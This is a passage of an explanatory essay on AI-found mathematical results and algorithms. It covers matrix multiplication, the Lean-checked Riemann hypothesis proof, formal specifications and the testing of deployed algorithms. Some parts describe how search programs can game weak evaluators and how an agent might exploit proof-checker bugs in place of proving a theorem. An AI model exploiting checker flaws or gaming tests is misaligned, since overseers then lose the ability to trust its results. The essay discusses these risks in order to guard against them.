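$$a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 = (a_1 + b_2)(a_2 + b_1) - a_1a_2 - b_1b_2.$$

The last two products each involve only one of the matrices, so the method can compute them once per row or column and reuse them. For 4×4 matrices this takes 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications, the same number as AlphaEvolve's method, which came 57 years later. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the count to 46 with a method that also divides by two.

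But expanding the bracket produces b₂a₂ where the answer needs a₂b₂, and these are equal for numbers but generally not for matrices. Multiplying very large matrices requires splitting them into blocks, and the blocks into smaller blocks, so Winograd's trick fails at the first split. A method with 48 products that works on blocks takes about n^2.79 operations for n×n matrices, because log₄ 48 ≈ 2.79, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's. Mathematicians already had methods for very large matrices with exponents near 2.37, so this wasn't a record, but those methods are too cumbersome to use.

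The kind of arithmetic also matters. In 2022 AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, found a method with 47 products that works on blocks, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve's method was therefore the first that works on blocks to improve on Strassen for complex matrices, and the claim to be first is false without those conditions.

Other researchers soon removed one of the method's limits. Its original weights include imaginary numbers, so multiplying real matrices with it requires complex arithmetic, and one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones. In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed the method into an equivalent one with only rational weights. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) describes a general procedure that either produces rational versions of a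 complex method or proves that none exists. Checking the 4,096 equations had established that the original weights were correct, but not that a version without imaginary numbers was possible.

### What people add by interpreting a result

The same thing happened on a larger scale with Nikodym sets, which Georgiev and colleagues studied in the plane and in higher dimensions. A Nikodym set is part of a grid of q^d points in d dimensions, where arithmetic wraps around so that every line has exactly q points. Every point of the grid must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to delete as many points as possible from the full grid without breaking this rule.

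One simple way is to delete points at random, each with probability p. About q^(d−1) lines pass through any given point, and the chance that a line loses none of its other points is about e^(−pq). The rule keeps holding as long as plenty of lines survive at every point, so roughly

$$q^{d-1}e^{-pq} > 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{(d-1)\ln q}{q}.$$

In three dimensions, this deletes about 2q² ln q points.

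AlphaEvolve's programs found better sets for particular values of q by deleting the points of curved surfaces instead, but the surfaces were complicated and hard to analyse. Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians, simplified the idea in a separate paper, *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (2025), which combines surfaces given by quadratic equations with random deletion. Such a surface has about q^(d−1) points. Deleting that many points at random leaves about 37% of lines untouched, but the surface misses about half of all lines, because a quadratic equation has no solution about half the time. In three dimensions the new construction deletes about 2.44q² ln q points, 22% more than random deletion.

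Tao credits AlphaEvolve and another Google tool, Deep Think, with inspiring the construction, and says the final proofs are entirely human. The search could test only one value of q at a time, but his theorem covers all large odd values. The paper also contains a new construction in two dimensions, but its size only matches known bounds, so telling the new bound from the old one required a literature search.

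A proof by an OpenAI model left less for a person to add. It concerns the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured that this number grows barely faster than n, but the proof showed that for infinitely many n it is at least n^(1+δ), for some fixed δ above zero. The proof didn't give a value for δ. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that 0.014 works. With that value, the extra factor n^δ doesn't reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10²¹, so a search that counted pairs in drawings of a few thousand points would probably not have revealed that the conjecture was false.

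### The circuit bound that OpenAI didn't announce

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a preprint titled *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths* and credited it to an unnamed internal model. The exponent, ω, is the lowest power such that people can multiply two n×n matrices in about n^ω steps when n is large. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. In October, OpenAI had published a method that takes about n^(9/4) steps. The November preprint claims that no method can have a lower exponent.

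In the post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that the answer of 9/4 is a shock, and that it is an even bigger shock that the model could prove any lower bound above 2. Complexity theorists have many ways to show that a fast algorithm exists but very few to show that none does.

Kasanmascheff outlines the argument in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. It begins with a circuit that sorts a list and compares neighbouring items to check whether any item appears twice, a problem called element distinctness. If the exponent were below 9/4, many such circuits could be compressed into a single smaller one. Repeating the compression would eventually make the circuits smaller than a minimum size that the preprint derives for checking lists, which is a contradiction, so the exponent can't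 be below 9/4.

Two outside researchers, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT, noticed that the minimum size might matter more than the theorem it was used to prove. It applies to general Boolean circuits, which are built from simple logic gates like those in a computer chip. Fakti.bg gives the bound as n(log n)^a gates, where n is the size of the input and a is a positive constant. For problems of this kind, earlier researchers had only proved that the number of gates grows at least in proportion to n. The new bound needn't be much larger in practice. If a were 0.1, the logarithmic factor would be only about 1.35 for an input of a million bits. The bound matters because it grows faster than n, which researchers had been trying to prove since the early 1970s.

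OpenAI didn't present the bound as a result. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), which relays a New Scientist report of 4 December, says the preprint's abstract mentions it as something a lower exponent would violate. Readers could easily miss it, and a Russian news article from the day after publication, *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), summarises the same proof but describes the bound for lists as already known. Zamir told New Scientist that the bound could matter more than everything OpenAI's models had proved before. He doesn't know whether anyone at OpenAI reviewed the text before publication, and OpenAI didn't answer New Scientist's questions. Its staff may have noticed the bound and chosen not to draw attention to it.

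By early December, the parts of the work had reached different stages of confirmation:

| Claim | Formalised in Lean? | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| The exponent is at least 9/4, without division | yes | none published by 26 November |
| The same, with division allowed | reports disagree | none published by 26 November |
| At least ½n^(9/4) multiplications and divisions at every size | no | none published by 26 November |
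| Element distinctness needs more than a linear number of gates | not fully | Zamir is confident, but no formal review |

On the second row, the Russian article says the Lean proof covers only methods without division, but Kasanmascheff says it also covers methods with division. OpenAI may have extended the proof between the two reports. The disagreement probably doesn't affect the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division saves at most a constant factor in such calculations, at least with real or complex numbers. In an audit that used AI tools, three proof checkers accepted the version without division.

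The formula in the third row has no bearing on AlphaEvolve's method. For 4×4 matrices, it gives a minimum of 12 multiplications, which is fewer than the 16 entries in the product. For n×n matrices, it exceeds n² only when n is larger than 16.

Infobae reports that the circuit bound follows from the formalised part with little extra mathematics, and that Zamir is sure the bound is correct. A separate preprint of 4 December states the bound on its own, but Fakti.bg notes that nobody has peer-reviewed that either. In September, the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun published a preprint arguing that the exponent is exactly 2, which contradicts OpenAI's claim. The Lean proof favours OpenAI, provided that its formal statement means what people take it to mean.

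A language model can flag a by-product like this one. Anthropic reports that it asked its model Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Claude didn't solve it but produced a different result on the same subject, offered to write it up, and recommended that a number theorist check it. Two mathematicians at Anthropic then examined the work. One case of each kind can't show how often models report such results or fail to point them out. But the cases suggest a simple precaution. A model could list every intermediate step in a long proof that would be a new result on its own, and the list could go to specialists, who would still have to judge which steps matter.

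### Must people understand an algorithm to accept it?

People don't need to know why AlphaEvolve's 48 products work to be sure that they multiply 4×4 matrices correctly, because checking 4,096 equations proves it for all such matrices. Requiring an explanation can also lead people to reject good programs, such as the Gemini probe with its comments about "Holographic Attention".

There may also be too many results to understand. thezvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, and that the model used an average of about three hours of computing per solution. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz and other leading experts spent weeks on just one of these proofs, of the Unique Games Conjecture. If each group took one specialist four weeks, the whole release would take almost 29 years of work. Refusing to use any result until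 then would waste a great deal of correct mathematics, but accepting everything at once would also have been wrong, because OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof.

In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Aaronson (2026) discusses an AI system's proof of a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, about when quantum computers can beat ordinary ones. He wrote that he didn't yet understand the proof but believed it, because it had a Lean certificate and because other experts had gone through it and understood it.

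One reason to require understanding is that people want to learn from a result as well as know that it is correct. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) is about OpenAI's 166-page proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Mathematicians believed the proof was correct, but James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who has worked with AlphaEvolve, said the paper "doesn't teach us much" in its current form. They had hoped for new tools for studying turbulence, which the answer alone doesn't provide.

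Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose a hypothesis that OpenAI and Anthropic now say their models have disproved, makes the same point about algorithms. In AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), he says the thought process behind a solution is often more valuable than the solution. The Nikodym sets are an example, since Tao's theorem came from studying how AlphaEvolve's programs worked. The circuit bound is another, if it is correct, since it was only a step towards the exponent.

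Understanding a result can also reveal that people have accepted something other than what they think. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean proof probably does solve the problem, but a reader who assumed it verified the paper's argument would have been mistaken.

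How people can tell a surprising algorithm from an error depends on how much of the claim the evaluator checks. If an exact check covers all of it, as with the algorithm that uses 48 multiplications, people can accept the algorithm without understanding it. If the evidence is a set of measurements, accepting the algorithm means assuming that it will behave similarly in conditions nobody has measured. Knowing how it works is one of the few ways to judge whether it will. Another is to test it in more conditions, as Thompson did with additional chips. This works well when people can list the conditions that matter, and Thompson learned some of them by taking the first circuit apart.

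Explaining a result is becoming a separate job from finding it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI set up groups of outside experts for its results in computer science and physics, and says they will get the credit for the explanations they write. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) similarly explains the proof of the conjecture about quantum computers. It splits the proof into four main steps and accepts weaker numerical bounds than the original's to make the ideas easier to see. Blanc, Docter and colleagues used Anthropic's public models in the process, and Moshkovitz used GPT-6 Astra. Impagliazzo expects AI to do much of the solving now, leaving people to verify and explain, but he isn't confident that this division will last beyond next year.

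## Can a formal proof replace human checking?

Aaronson believed a proof that he didn't yet understand partly because it had a Lean certificate. Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes its two parts. A large part, which users keep extending, translates what a person or an AI model writes into elementary steps. A small part, the *kernel*, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the translation produces a bad step, the kernel rejects it, so the validity of a proof depends only on the kernel.

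The kernel starts from a few axioms, which it accepts without proof, along with definitions and a statement to be proved, all of which somebody has to supply. For example, an AI model translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that, for every file smaller than about a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed file gives back the original. But a compressor and decompressor that simply copied their input would satisfy the same statement without compressing anything.

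People therefore have to ask three separate questions about a verified program:

- Is the proof valid?
- Does the statement say what they meant?
- Does the real system match the definitions?

The kernel checks only whether the proof is valid. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* warn that a machine-checked proof can certify the wrong theorem if somebody mistranslates the informal claim into Lean. Even a proof of the right theorem can't show that a disk stores the bytes the program sends to it.

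### Sixteen tests that cover every input

A sorting network shows how a proof can replace an endless series of tests. It consists of wires that each carry a value and a fixed list of comparators. Each comparator looks at two wires and swaps their values if the lower-numbered wire has the larger one. With four wires, these five comparators sort any four numbers:

$$(1,2),\ (3,4),\ (1,3),\ (2,4),\ (2,3).$$

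Nobody can test every set of four numbers, but by the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every string of zeros and ones sorts all inputs. Testing a four-wire network therefore takes only 2⁴ = 16 strings.

To see why, suppose a network fails on some input, so that a value a comes out just before a smaller value b. Replace each input value x by f(x), which is 1 if x is at least a and 0 otherwise. This replacement never reverses the order of two values, so

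$$f(\min(x,y)) = \min(f(x), f(y)), \qquad f(\max(x,y)) = \max(f(x), f(y)).$$

Replacing the values before they enter a comparator therefore has the same effect as replacing them afterwards, and this holds for the whole network too. On the new input, the network outputs a 1 just before a 0, so it also fails on a string of zeros and ones. If it passes all 16 strings, it cannot fail on any input.

The first two comparators sort each half of the string into 00, 01 or 11, which leaves nine cases:

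| After (1,2) and (3,4) | After (1,3) and (2,4) | After (2,3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0000 | 0000 |
| 0001 | 0001 | 0001 |
| 0011 | 0011 | 0011 |
| 0100 | 0001 | 0001 |
| 0101 | 0101 | 0011 |
| 0111 | 0111 | 0111 |
| 1100 | 0011 | 0011 |
| 1101 | 0111 | 0111 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1111 |

All nine strings end up sorted, and only 0101 needs the last comparator. The advantage of checking strings of 0s and 1s instead of orderings grows quickly with the number of wires. For 16 wires, there are 65,536 strings, compared with about 21 trillion ways to order 16 different numbers.

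The principle applies only to networks of comparators, however. Suppose a search could write any program, and its evaluator ran the same 16 tests. A program that sorts zeros and ones but returns every other input unchanged would get a perfect score. Whoever sets up the search has to know what the theorem assumes and limit the candidates accordingly. For general programs, the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A network can only move values around, but a general program could return four zeros every time and still satisfy "the output is in order".

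Even for a network, the proof doesn't cover running time, so a network with a thousand useless comparators added at the end would still pass. It also doesn't cover the order of equal items. A clinic that sorts patients by urgency may want those with equal urgency to stay in order of arrival. Given the items 2a, 2b, 1, 3, where 2a and 2b have equal value, the network returns 1, 2b, 2a, 3, which reverses them.

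The proof also assumes that the comparison function puts all values in a consistent order. This assumption often fails on computers because of NaN ("not a number"), a special value that results from calculations such as 0/0. The test "x > y" is false whenever x or y is NaN. If the input is 3, NaN, 1, 2, the five comparators return 1, NaN, 3, 2, with the 3 before the 2. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover this input.

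### The Kakeya pipeline

In 2025 Georgiev and colleagues used three AI systems to get from a search result to a formal proof about small Kakeya sets. Like a Nikodym set, a Kakeya set is part of a grid of q^d points, but it must contain a complete line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a program that constructs small Kakeya sets. Its evaluator could test the program only for particular values of q, so the general pattern was still a guess. The team gave the program to Deep Think, which proved that the construction works and derived a formula for its size. AlphaProof, a Google system that writes Lean proofs, then turned Deep Think's proof into one that Lean could check.

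Once the formal proof exists, AlphaEvolve's evaluator no longer matters. A bug in it might have led the search to a bad construction, but that construction would have had no valid proof. Someone still has to read the formal statement and check that it requires a line in every direction, since a statement that left out one direction would allow smaller sets. The proof also can't show that the sets are new.

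AlphaProof could not prove the four-dimensional case, probably because the proof needs the large theory of elliptic curves, which arise when counting the points of the construction. A paper can cite a theorem from that theory in one line, but a Lean proof can use the theorem only if somebody has already proved it in Lean or the system proves it along the way.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

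On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no conventional paper. In the note, he says he is presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

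The hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, states it in one line, which in ordinary notation says that for every complex number s,

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \ldots\},\quad s \neq 1 \ \Longrightarrow\ \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Each condition matters. The negative even numbers are known zeros of the zeta function, so the statement would be false without that exception. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one and the statement excludes that point. A wrong condition could also make the statement worthless. If it covered only numbers with a real part above 1, it would be easy to prove, because the zeta function has no zeros there.

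Before the checks were finished, James Maynard said he was 98 or 99 percent certain that the proof was right, according to a news report quoted on the blog Off the Kuff. But he warned that people must make sure a Lean check is "proving the thing that you want it to be proving".

In this case they could do so quickly. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the formal statement more than a year earlier, so Alpöge did not write it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and that two independent tools found it identical to the theorem in Alpöge's code. Someone could still have altered Mathlib itself, for example by redefining the zeta function. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the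 Riemann Hypothesis*, compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official ones, byte for byte, and found no differences.

He also listed the axioms. An author can declare the hard part of a proof to be an axiom, and the kernel will accept everything built on it. Alpöge's five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026) got the same result in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A separately written kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas the theorems depend on. Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model helped find the proof. That is a weakness in principle, but the kernels are ordinary programs, and dozens of other people compiled the code themselves.

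### Who checks the checker?

A kernel is also an evaluator, and a flaw in it could let through a false theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that for years people found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel. In 2026 AI models became good at finding them, and there was a short spike in bugs found in Lean and other proof assistants. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to.

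People usually guard against kernel bugs by checking a proof with several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, because these are unlikely to share a bug. This doesn't help if the logic they all implement is inconsistent. Breitner therefore built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. That proof assumes standard set theory, so doubting Lean's logic would mean doubting the basis of most mathematics. Con-leche also accepted Alpöge's proof. A Lean file is also a program and could interfere with its own check, so the volunteers ran the kernels on an exported copy that contains no runnable code.

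With this many checks, an invalid proof is very unlikely. Sutherland put the chance that something is wrong at "approximately zero", according to Xataka. Human referees have rarely been that sure of a long proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then worked on a machine-checked version from 2003 to 2014.

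A proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, came out on the same day as Alpöge's. He wrote it without AI over almost 12 years. Brian Conrad of Stanford University, his former thesis adviser, called it credible and without major gaps. According to TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem*, several people then used AI to identify possible problems in it. Masullo had said that the draft wasn't ready to be shared, so it isn't a fair test of what human referees can do. But nobody could settle within a day whether it was correct, while the kernels did so for a far longer proof.

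### Objections to the release

Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. The objection is to Alpöge's conduct as a mathematician, so checking the proof with a kernel cannot resolve it. Proofs should provide understanding as well as certainty, as the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* also holds. Releasing a proof without an explanation lets the author claim the theorem and leaves others to explain it. In September, after the Navier–Stokes proofs, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) had already described Lean as a time-stamp that people use to claim a theorem before writing it up properly.

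Alpöge says that writing out the full argument would have been routine, but the result would have been huge and unreadable, so he released only the Lean code. In his note, he mentions a version of more than 250,000 pages. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) repeats the figure as fact, but according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis*, he later said it was a joke.

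The release did let others start work immediately. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. They also produced a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Shortening a paper proof can introduce errors, but the team could check this formal one by rerunning the kernels. Rubinstein checked the compact edition and found that six kernels accepted it and its five theorems were unchanged.

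Explaining the proof has been slower. Rubinstein's 265-page draft, written with AI tools, still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page account of the central argument, which MeteoWeb says omits the computational detail. Two other accounts, also written largely with AI, exceed 1,100 pages each. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, nobody had shown a serious error by the end of November, but there had been no complete independent human review either.

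The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes. The listing therefore doesn't imply doubt about the kernels' results. The proof also covers a generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for all L-functions.

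### Proving part of an algorithm safe

For most practical algorithms, nobody can write down everything that makes them good. *From Intents to Algorithms* (Ojaghi, Vilalta and Muñoz, 2026) deals with this by separating what must always hold from what can vary. Its system, VERA-TN, searches for rules that decide how a transport network, which carries data between cities or districts, should handle requests for capacity. Each request specifies two places, a bandwidth, a maximum delay and a priority.

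A candidate controls only the order in which the network considers requests and how it ranks the possible paths for each one. Ordinary code that the search can't change does the rest. It lists paths without loops and removes those that are too slow. It then makes a reservation only if the chosen path is valid, every link on it has enough free capacity, and the request uses a single path. The researchers prove that, under their stated assumptions, any candidate produces an allocation that meets these four constraints. The proof depends only on the fixed code, so they don't need a new one for each candidate.

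Suppose a link has 10 units of free capacity. A critical service with priority 5 needs 6 units, and two ordinary services with priority 1 need 5 each. If a candidate puts the ordinary services first, they fill the link and the critical one gets nothing. If it puts the critical service first, neither of the others fits. Both outcomes meet all four constraints, but the total priority served is 2 in the first and 5 in the second.

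The quality of the decisions therefore has to be measured. VERA-TN measures how much priority a candidate serves, how congested the links become and how well the network copes with failures. On 150 held-out cases, the evolved rule scored 0.958 for priority, random search with the same budget scored 0.952, and serving the highest priority first scored 0.940. The gain over random search is statistically detectable but small. The rule didn't reduce congestion compared with an exact solver, and training on failures had no clear benefit (p = 0.051).

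These results come from a prototype that adjusts ten numbers in a fixed formula. In the full design, a language model would write the rules, but the researchers haven't tested that yet. The measured gains might not carry over to the full design, but the safety argument should, because it doesn't depend on who or what writes the rules. It does require the fixed code to keep the model's code away from the reservations.

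The paper also proves a smaller result about its reference score, which shows how an assumption can limit a proof. The score adds up the priorities of the accepted requests and subtracts a small penalty for delay:

$$\sum_{k} \pi_k a_k \;-\; \epsilon \sum_{k} \frac{D_k}{L_k}.$$

Here πₖ is the priority of request k, aₖ is 1 if the network accepts it and 0 if not, Dₖ is the delay on its path (0 if refused) and Lₖ is the maximum delay allowed. Delay should only break ties. No accepted request can exceed its maximum delay, so with R requests the second sum is at most R. If ε is below 1/R, the penalty is below 1, and a gain of one priority point always outweighs it.

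With nine requests, the researchers' formula sets ε to 0.05, so the penalty is at most 0.45. That is too small to outweigh a difference in priority, but only because priorities are whole numbers. If an operator used priorities in steps of 0.1, a shorter delay could outweigh a more important service. The operator would then get the wrong decisions even though the proof was still valid.

The capacity guarantee is similarly limited, because it covers the network only as the software records it. If the recorded load on a link is out of date, the fixed code can approve a reservation that overloads the real link. Ojaghi and colleagues leave for later any tests on a more realistic copy of a network.

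### Does proof remove judgement or move it?

Xataka compares Lean's kernel to an auditor who doesn't need to know a company's business, only whether its accounts add up, and concludes that once the auditor approves there is nothing more to say. For the Riemann hypothesis this is nearly right. People had to judge only one line of specification and the definitions behind it, and experts had done so before anyone had a proof. Moving human judgement from the proof to the specification spared people from reading 17 million lines.

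A proof can pass a formal checker and still prove the wrong statement. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof passes Lean, yet mathematicians dispute whether it answers the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. OpenAI's matrix-multiplication preprint is only partly formalised, so people still have to check the rest in the usual way. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's result that relies on three extra axioms, each meant to restate a published theorem. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so someone has to compare them with the published theorems, which Root.cz reports had not yet been done.

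Discovered algorithms tend to be harder to specify than famous conjectures. Mathematicians have agreed on the definition of the zeta function for more than a century, whereas there is no shared definition of a good load balancer. In the Berkeley problem, people can state and prove that every expert keeps at least one copy, but they can't prove that a balance of 0.66 is worth having until someone says what the operator needs.

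Formal proofs are getting much easier to produce. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Superinteressante that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so only critical software such as cryptography justified the expense. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had planned five years for a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of AI agents completed one in just under two weeks. That proof followed a known argument, so it doesn't show that new proofs will be as easy. But if proving keeps getting easier, writing the specification will take up a growing share of the work.

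Part of that work can be automated too. A model can draft a specification, and people can test the draft without reading any proofs by trying it on programs whose quality they already know. For example, a sorting specification is missing a requirement if it accepts a program that always returns four zeros. People can also derive consequences from the draft and check whether those are believable, as they have done with some of what Alpöge's theorem implies about the primes.

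A formal proof is safer to rely on when whoever writes it doesn't also control the statement being proved. Members of the Lean community describe replying to doubtful claims with "you changed the theorem statement" or "you are assuming these axioms". One recommends settling the statement beforehand in a separate file that uses only Mathlib's definitions. In a search for algorithms, people can likewise approve the specification before the search begins and keep it where no candidate can edit it.

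## What should be tested before a discovered algorithm is put to use?

A program can meet its specification and still be a poor choice for a live system. It may slow down under heavy load, fail in ways that staff can't repair, or suit only last year's traffic. People therefore test the best program from a search again before they use it, and they have to make a decision at each step.

| Step | What it can reveal | What a person decides |
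|---|---|---|
| Code review | hidden assumptions, needless complexity | whether staff could maintain this code |
| Correctness tests | wrong outputs | which inputs the program has to handle |
| More faithful simulator | gains that depend on a simplification | how closely the simulator must match the real system |
| Stress tests | failures in rare conditions | which conditions to prepare for |
| Staged rollout | problems that no test included | who gets the program first, and when to expand |
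| Monitoring | slow decline, changes in use | which measurements should raise an alarm |
| Way back | whether the old program still works | who may order a return to it, and when |

Quick tests usually come before slow ones, as in an evaluation cascade. Suppose a search produces 8,000 candidates and a full test takes an hour. Testing them all would take 8,000 hours. If a one-second test removes 90% of them and a one-minute test removes 90% of the rest, only 80 need the full test, and the total falls to about 96 hours. But a quick test on small inputs may reject a program whose advantage appears only on large ones, and a rejected program doesn't reach the later tests.

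### Google Cloud's three gates

AlphaEvolve's customers build their own cascades. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends three gates:

1. **Validation** examines the code before its main part runs, looking for syntax errors and security violations. A program that fails skips the other gates and gets a huge penalty, such as −10¹².
2. **Verification** runs the program in isolation on tests of correctness. The share of tests it passes affects its penalty.
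3. **Evaluation** measures what the customer wants to improve, such as speed or memory use.

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* adds that validation can include security reviews and compliance checks. During the search, these have to be automatic scans because nobody can review thousands of candidates by hand, but the chosen algorithm still needs a human review.

The same page advises customers to treat even hard constraints as soft ones. This is sensible during a search, because partial credit guides it, but it is dangerous at approval if the penalties are small, because a fast program that fails tests can then outscore a correct one. Google Cloud also suggests penalties of 10,000 or more, which would prevent this. Whatever the penalty, people should rerun the leading candidates before approval and reject any that fails a required test.

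*Evaluator implementation patterns* describes failure logs as a debugging aid that doesn't guide the search, but according to the *Logical architecture* page, they go into later prompts. If they do, a log that describes a held-out case would reveal it to the model, so customers should keep details of held-out cases out of the logs.

The gates end when the evaluator returns a score. Customers have to arrange the rollout, the monitoring and the way back themselves.

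### AlphaEvolve's uses at Google

Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, can strand resources. If a machine has idle processor cores but no free memory, no job can use the cores. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that ranks machines for each new job so that less capacity is stranded. Let c be the processor capacity the job needs divided by what the machine has free, and m the same fraction for memory. The published rule is

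$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and a higher score is better. The two ratios add up to 2 when c equals m and to more otherwise, so the rule prefers machines whose free resources match the shape of the job. The terms c and m favour machines with plenty of room.

Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free scores −3, and one with 40 cores and 20 gigabytes free scores about −9. The job goes to the first machine, which still has room for another job of the same size. Placing it on the second machine would have left 36 cores free with only 4 gigabytes.

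Novikov and colleagues scored candidate rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads, then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. They rolled it out to Google's entire fleet, where measurements agreed with the simulator. They reported that by May 2025 it had been in production for over a year. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing capacity. It only ranks machines that can already run the job, so a bad ranking can waste capacity but can't put a job where it doesn't fit. VERA-TN separates fixed safety code from the evolved rule in the same way.

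The white paper describes three other uses:

| Use | Checks | Who confirmed it | Role of readable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling | simulator, held-out workloads, measurements after rollout | the team; no approver named | one reason for choosing the rule |
| Chip circuit | tests that the circuit's function is unchanged | the chip's designers | AlphaEvolve wrote in the designers' own language, Verilog |
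| Attention kernel | comparison with the original on random inputs | human experts, for all possible inputs | none stated |
| Dividing up large matrix multiplications | half of the matrix shapes held out | not stated | none stated |

Novikov and colleagues preferred the scheduling rule to one from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. They say code is easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. But the rule also performed better, so their preference doesn't show how much performance they would have given up for readability.

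The circuit change removed unnecessary bits from a part of Google's AI chips that multiplies matrices. Design software later found the same saving independently, so the finished chips would probably have had it anyway.

AlphaEvolve made the attention kernel, which performs a central calculation in language models, 32% faster by editing compiler-generated code in a form meant for debugging. Random tests took little enough computation to run on every edit, but they can miss a rare input, so experts then confirmed the final version. The matrix-multiplication rule made its kernel 23% faster on average and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. It changes only how the kernel divides the work, so the answers should stay correct.

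In May 2026 Novikov and colleagues reported newer uses of AlphaEvolve, including one in Spanner, a Google database, where it cut the ratio of data written to storage to the amount requested by 20%. It also suggested compiler changes that reduced the space software takes up by nearly 9%, and found better caching rules in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. Google cites no outside check for any of these figures. It also gives no area or power saving for a new chip circuit that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, calls counterintuitive.

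The customer results come from named companies but have no published measurements. Klarna doubled the training speed of a model, Schrödinger sped up molecular simulations about fourfold, and FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4%, saving over 15,000 kilometres a year. If both FM Logistic figures describe the same routes, those routes totalled roughly 144,000 kilometres a year, or about 400 a day, so the test probably covered a small part of the company's traffic. An employee of PacBio, which makes DNA sequencers, confirms that accuracy improved, but doesn't repeat Google's figure of 30% fewer errors.

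### Ten weeks of review for AlphaDev's sorting routines

AlphaDev, an earlier system that Google DeepMind announced in 2023, used reinforcement learning to build short routines from processor instructions. Its routines for sorting three, four or five numbers went into LLVM's C++ library, whose sorting function a great many programs use. The public review of this code is an unusually complete record of what people found in it after it had passed AlphaDev's own tests.

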